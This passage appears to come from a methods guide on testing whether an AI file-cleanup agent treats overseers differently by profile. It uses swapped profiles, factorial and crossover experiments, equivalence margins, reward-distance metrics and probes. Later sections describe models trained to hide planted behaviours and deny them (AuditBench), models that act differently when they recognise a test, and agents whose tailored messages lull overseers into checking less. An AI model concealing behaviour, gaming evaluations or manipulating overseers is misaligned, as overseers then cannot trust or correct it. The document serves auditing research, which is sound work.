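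Language models can also give different answers to identical inputs. To measure this, *EQUITRIAGE* ran 500 patient descriptions through one model twice with the temperature setting, which controls randomness, at zero. Suppose the cleanup agent makes different decisions on 10% of folders when given identical inputs. If its decisions also differ on 10% of folders when Ben's profile replaces Ana's, that alone is no evidence of leakage. The tester should look for more disagreement than this, or for changes that mostly go in one direction.

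*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) swapped one field at a time in the profiles of simulated survey respondents. It warns that a common way of reporting such results, dividing the average shift by how much the shifts vary, makes a tiny effect look large if it is about the same for everyone. A difference in deletion rates, in percentage points, is easier to interpret.

Testers need to decide in advance how to count unclear replies. In the profession study, the ratings that Fourie and colleagues recovered from hedged replies were lower than the clear ratings in the same conditions, so leaving them out would have biased the averages upward. A tester of the cleanup agent could count "it depends" as a third outcome alongside "delete" and "keep". If the agent gives only written advice, testers could use the grading rules in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which involve comparing a response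 with one written after all signs of the user's identity have been removed. Changes in substance count, but changes in tone, length or level of detail do not.

### Separate profiles for asking and deciding

A profile swap starts from fixed evidence, so it can't detect leakage through the evidence. In a factorial test, the agent collects its own evidence from a simulated overseer, a program that has a fixed preference about every folder and gives wrong answers at a known rate. Since the program's preferences can't change, leakage through the person is impossible.

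The agent sees one profile while it asks its questions. Before it decides, the tester either leaves that profile in place or replaces it with the other one. All four combinations use the same folders and the same simulated overseer. Suppose the agent deletes these shares of the folders (the figures are invented):

| | Ana's profile when deciding | Ben's profile when deciding |
| --- | --- | --- |
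| Ana's profile when asking | 30% | 41% |
| Ben's profile when asking | 36% | 47% |

Using Ben's profile for asking raises the deletion rate by 6 points, from 30% to 36% when Ana's profile is used for deciding and from 41% to 47% when Ben's is. Using Ben's profile for deciding raises it by 11 points. If the overseer's circumstances don't justify these differences, the 6 points are leakage through the evidence and the 11 points are direct leakage. Comparing only ordinary sessions with Ana and Ben would show rates of 30% and 47%, but not which part of the agent to repair.

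The tester has to rule out legitimate reasons for both effects. If the profile for deciding lists Ana's answers as more reliable, the agent should give them more weight, so the tester should supply the same reliability figure in both columns. The agent may also have good reason to ask Ana fewer questions, so the tester should fix the number of questions. Any remaining effect would then come from what the agent asked and how. Counting wrong deletions would also help, because an agent can delete the right number of folders but choose the wrong ones.

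The two effects might not be additive. If the bottom right figure were 60% instead of 47%, using Ben's profile for asking would add 6 points when Ana's profile was present for the decision and 19 points when Ben's was. This could happen if Ben's questions produce ambiguous answers and the agent resolves the ambiguity differently for novices. Such combinations are harder to detect because the margin of error is larger. With 1,000 conversations in each cell, it would be about 3 points for the original asking effect and about 6 points for the difference between 6 and 19.

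The simulated overseer should have at least two versions, one that answers like Ana and one that answers like Ben. A one-line question may be clear to an expert but mislead a novice, so a test with only one version could miss most of the leakage or exaggerate it.

### Replaying conversations

Each cell in the factorial test uses new conversations, so some of the difference between cells comes from chance variation in the questions and answers. The tester can remove this variation by recording one conversation and giving it to the agent twice, changing only the profile for deciding.

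A recorded conversation also contains clues about the person. Five one-line questions suggest an expert even if the profile describes a novice, so part of the 6-point asking effect might be direct leakage. To check this, the tester can rewrite Ana's questions in the style meant for Ben while leaving the options and answers unchanged. If the agent decides differently, it is responding to the style.

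Recordings also make possible a yoked design, a method from animal-learning experiments in which one animal receives the events that another's behavior produced. Half of the overseers would get messages written for them. Each person in the other half would review the same folders as a partner with a different profile and get the messages written for that partner. Both halves would read the same messages, so only the fit between message and reader would differ. If people with tailored messages approved more deletions, the fit would be responsible. If both halves differed by the same amount from a third group that got plain descriptions of the folders, the content of the messages would be responsible.

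### Following real people

Only a study with human participants can show whether the agent's messages change what people want or how carefully they check. In a crossover experiment, every participant spends one month with tailored messages and one with standard messages, in random order. Before the first month, after each month, and again some weeks later, participants say what they would do with a fixed set of folders. Someone other than the agent writes the folder descriptions, so that the test measures changes in preferences rather than the effect of the latest message.

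Parts of this design already exist. Teng and colleagues measured people's moral judgments before a conversation, right after it and two weeks later. Zheng and colleagues planted known mistakes in recommendations, which is a good way to measure whether people check them. They used 18 schedules so that each mistake appeared equally often with and without clarifying questions, but they assigned each person to only one of these two conditions.

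The planted mistakes must be neither too easy nor too hard to find. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, but only one noticed one with a misreported source. Hardly anyone would have found the second kind of mistake in any condition, so the experiment could not have shown a decline in checking. The researchers used only the first kind in the main study. The cleanup team could plant mistakes in a copy of the drive so that nobody would lose any files.

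A crossover lets the tester compare people with themselves, which removes much of the variation between them. The drawback is that a lasting change in preferences carries over into the next month. Suppose tailored messages permanently lower the share of folders people want to keep by about 10 points:

| Group | Before | After the first month | After the second month | Six weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
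| Tailored messages first | 60% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Standard messages first | 60% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

Averaged over both groups, people want to keep 49.5% of the folders after a month of tailored messages and 54.5% after a month of standard ones. This 5-point difference is only about half the real effect, because the group that started with tailored messages had already changed before its standard month began. In the first month alone, the difference is 9 points. The tester should therefore use only the first month to measure lasting changes in preferences, and both months to measure effects that probably fade quickly, such as careless checking.

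### How small a difference is small enough

A profile swap on 200 doubtful folders may show no significant difference even if the profile has an effect. If the decisions under the two profiles differ for 10% of the folders, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, and the test would miss a real difference of 3 points nearly three times out of four.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the tester first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The tester then has to rule out a difference that large in either direction, which means the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margin.

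With a margin of 2 points and 10% of pairs differing, the number of pairs needed for 90% power (a 90% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the profile really has no effect) is:

pairs needed = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.10 / 0.02² = about 2,700

With 2,700 pairs, the confidence interval extends about 1 point on either side of the measured difference, so the measured difference itself must be no more than about 1 point. If the true difference is zero, this will happen 90% of the time. The number of pairs depends heavily on both inputs:

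| Share of pairs that differ | Margin | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 points | 430 |
| 10% | 2 points | 2,700 |
| 20% | 2 points | 5,400 |
| 10% | 1 point | 10,800 |

A small real effect further increases the number of pairs needed. If the true difference is 1 point, 2,700 pairs will demonstrate equivalence only about half the time, and 90% power requires about 8,600 pairs. The pairs should also use different folders, because running the same 100 folders 27 times mostly gives a more precise estimate for those 100.

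A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well models solved the same puzzles in English and Korean. Four of 12 models showed a significant difference, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10. The paper calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but an agent whose deletion rate was 10 points higher for Ben's folders than for Ana's would hardly be treating them alike.

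The choice of margin therefore matters as much as the test. The translation study set its margin at 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically differed by more than that, and also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. This approach is sensible for translation scores, but the margin for deletions should depend on the harm. If the agent decides on 5,000 doubtful folders a year, a difference of 2 percentage points means it would treat 100 of them differently because of the profile. The people who could lose those folders, including the researcher from another department who stores data on the drive, should decide whether that is acceptable.

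Researchers should also choose the equivalence margin before anyone sees the results, because otherwise they can demonstrate equivalence by choosing a margin slightly wider than the interval they already have. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changing models' internal activity, reports a comparison in which every interval fell within a margin of 7 points. A reviewer had suggested that margin after the main results were known, so the paper calls the finding exploratory.

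Including easy cases can also let a system with leakage pass. If only a tenth of the test folders are doubtful, a 20-point difference on those folders becomes a 2-point difference overall. The margin should apply only to the doubtful folders.

A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. Suppose the profile has no effect for 95 overseers out of 100 but raises the deletion rate by 20 percentage points for the other five. The average effect is 1 point, well within the margin. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. Repeat runs can reveal some of these effects. If the agent changes its decision on 10% of folders when the profile stays the same and on 16% when the profile changes, the profile is affecting some decisions even if the average difference is zero.

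Finding out who is affected is harder. In the news experiment, which had only about five articles per user, chance alone made some users appear strongly affected. A tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories, but Romanova and colleagues calculated that the results would look about as unequal if the effect were the same for everyone (0.758 against 0.761 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1). A team that wants to guarantee a 2-point margin for each of five groups of overseers therefore needs about 2,700 pairs per group, or 13,500 in all.

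### Comparing learned reward functions

The tests so far measure behavior. If the system has an explicit reward function, the tester can also let it learn one function from Ana and another from Ben, or from two simulated overseers with identical preferences, and measure the distance between the two functions. Comparing their numbers directly would not work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any decision.

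Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It has three steps:

1. Remove any "shaping" from both functions, meaning bonuses and penalties for intermediate steps that cancel out over the whole task and so don't change the best behavior.
2. Calculate the correlation r between the two functions' rewards over a chosen range of situations and actions.
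3. Convert the correlation into a distance, the square root of (1 − r) / 2.

The distance is 0 if the functions agree apart from scale and shaping, 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

In an earlier example, Ana and Ben valued folders identically, but the agent asked them about different folders and fitted a different straight line to each person's answers. The lines are perfectly correlated, so a tester who applied the third step to the lines alone would get a distance of 0. But the agent made different decisions for Ana and Ben after subtracting a storage cost of 0.4. If the tester includes this cost and compares the rewards for keeping and deleting over an even spread of folders, the correlation is 0.87 and the distance is 0.25. The agent makes opposite decisions for the two people on about a quarter of these folders. The tester therefore has to compare the complete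 functions that the agent uses to decide, including anything it adds to people's preferences.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits how much reward a system could lose by pursuing one when the other is correct. The limit is loose because the formula multiplies the distance by 16 and by several other factors, one of which grows if the system often encounters situations that the comparison rarely covered.

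DARD, a 2022 successor to EPIC, accounts for which situations can follow from which actions, but has no guarantee like EPIC's. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that EPIC's guarantee covers only the best behavior under each reward function. They define a family of distances that bound the worst possible loss from above and below, so a small distance guarantees that the loss is small, and a large one guarantees that a substantial loss is possible. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents STARC as the general framework for such distances. Computing EPIC exactly requires every possible step from one situation to another, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes is feasible only in small environments.

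The tester also needs to know how far apart two functions would be if the system learned both from Ana. Otherwise, a distance of 0.25 might reflect only the randomness of her answers. These methods work for a reward model or a deciding component that ends in a formula, but not for a language model that decides directly, because it has no reward function to compare.

### Reading and changing a model's representation of its user

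A tester with access to a language model's internal activity can look for a representation of the overseer and check whether it affects the model's decisions. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity to predict something, such as whether the user is an expert.

A successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems. Ana writes "just delete it", so a program that merely counted words could probably identify her as an impatient expert. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor (how well simple features of the input predict the answer) and a ceiling (how well the full input could predict it):

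share of the possible improvement = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe identifies experts correctly 90% of the time, a prediction from word counts is right 88% of the time, and the best possible prediction from the full text is right 95% of the time. The probe then gains only 2 of the 7 percentage points available beyond word counts. Garg applied this method to four influential claims based on probes, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of them.

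Changing the representation is more informative because it tests whether the model uses that representation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) did this for four user attributes, with questions whose answers depend on the attribute, such as how an older or younger person should exercise. Testing for leakage requires questions where the attribute should make no difference to the answer.

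Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a more precise version. They had a model read a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then trained a small add-on to compress the model's internal activity into 128 numbers and insert them into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, until that copy gave the same answers. Changing these numbers changes what the model assumes about the user without changing the text.

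In Llama-3.1-8B, this method changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for a standard method and 13% for random changes of the same size. Shifting the model's representation of the user's intentions also changed whether it refused a harmful request. Researchers could test the cleanup agent the same way by keeping all of Ana's messages, shifting the model's representation of her from "expert" toward "novice", and checking whether the agent's decision about the survey data changes.

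This test needs the random changes because in another model they alone changed 27% of the answers. Spillover is a bigger problem. When Holmov and colleagues targeted one attribute in Llama, an average of 37% of the answers about the other attributes changed too. If the cleanup agent deleted more after such an intervention, the cause might be a lower estimate of Ana's age or a higher estimate of her trust in AI.

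Probes can also fail when a profile is less explicit. Holmov and colleagues trained one kind of probe on messages that stated the user's attributes outright. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.43 on ordinary conversations. A probe that recognizes the line "Ana is an expert" might therefore fail to detect when a model infers her expertise from how she writes.

### Planting leakage to test the tests

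A test that finds no leakage is reassuring only if it would have detected leakage had there been any. The most direct way to check this is to build copies of the agent with known faults and give them to testers who don't know which copy has which fault. One copy could treat wrong deletions as less serious when the profile lists the user as an "expert". Another could leave "archive it" out of its questions to Ana, and a third could reassure Ben until he stopped checking. The testers should also get fault-free copies, to measure how often the tests raise a false alarm. By building in faults of 1, 2, 5 and 10 points, the team could find the smallest leakage that its tests reliably detect.

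Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this for other hidden behaviors in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it was trained not to admit to. One was excessive deference to users, which is fairly close to leakage. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behavior within ten guesses.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that read or changed the tested model's internal activity did worse than that, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%. The investigator identified excessive deference in 17 of 64 attempts with chat alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could read summaries of longer automated test conversations. That suggests some leakage might appear only over several messages,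 and a profile swap with a single decision would miss it.

These success rates probably underestimate what a targeted test could do, because the investigator didn't know what it was looking for, whereas someone who swaps profiles is looking for a specific effect. Models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples. A fault that arose naturally might be harder to find than either kind of learned behavior.

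The team should first confirm that the planted fault is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Seven passed, and a test that found nothing in one of the other six might still have been working correctly.

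### Simulated people, recognized tests and self-reports

Simulated overseers cost little to run and their preferences are known, but they behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

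Nine points is more than the 6-point asking effect in the factorial example. The comparison between cells can still be valid, because all four use the same simulated overseer, but the size of the effect may not carry over to people. If the agent leaves "archive it" out of its question, a real Ana may write "archive it" anyway, while a simulated one picks from the list. The simulation would then exaggerate the leakage. It would understate the leakage if reassuring messages swayed real people more easily than simulated ones. Running the test with several simulators and then repeating the most important comparisons with people would help.

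Models may also recognize that they are in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models, and in all of them a probe could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use better than chance. Garg's objection applies here too, since the probe may be picking up on the wording of the prompts. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognizes a test may behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it detects that its actions have no consequences. An agent that detected that the drive was fake might delete folders freely under both profiles, and the test would then show no difference between Ana and Ben.

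How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls it the blind spot of every behavioral test, and reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. But it also cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The cleanup team could reduce the risk by replaying real sessions on a copy of the real drive, which would look more like ordinary work than invented folders would.

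Asking people whether the agent influenced them is much easier than running these experiments, but the answers are unreliable. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an AI assistant, one participant denied any influence because they had rejected some of the suggestions. Another noticed that their text had moved away from their original position but was comfortable with this, since they could have changed it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 143 of 180 people said they often or always check an AI's details and weigh the options for themselves. When the researchers later explained the mistakes they had planted, people who had answered no clarifying questions said they had noticed half, but they had named only 38% in writing at the time.

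A model's account of itself is no better evidence. Fourie and colleagues asked their models whether the user's profession had influenced the moral rating they had just given, and the team could ask the cleanup agent a similar question. The team would have good reason to investigate if the agent said that Ana's expertise affected its decision, but would learn very little from a denial, since the AuditBench models also denied behaviors that their developers had planted.
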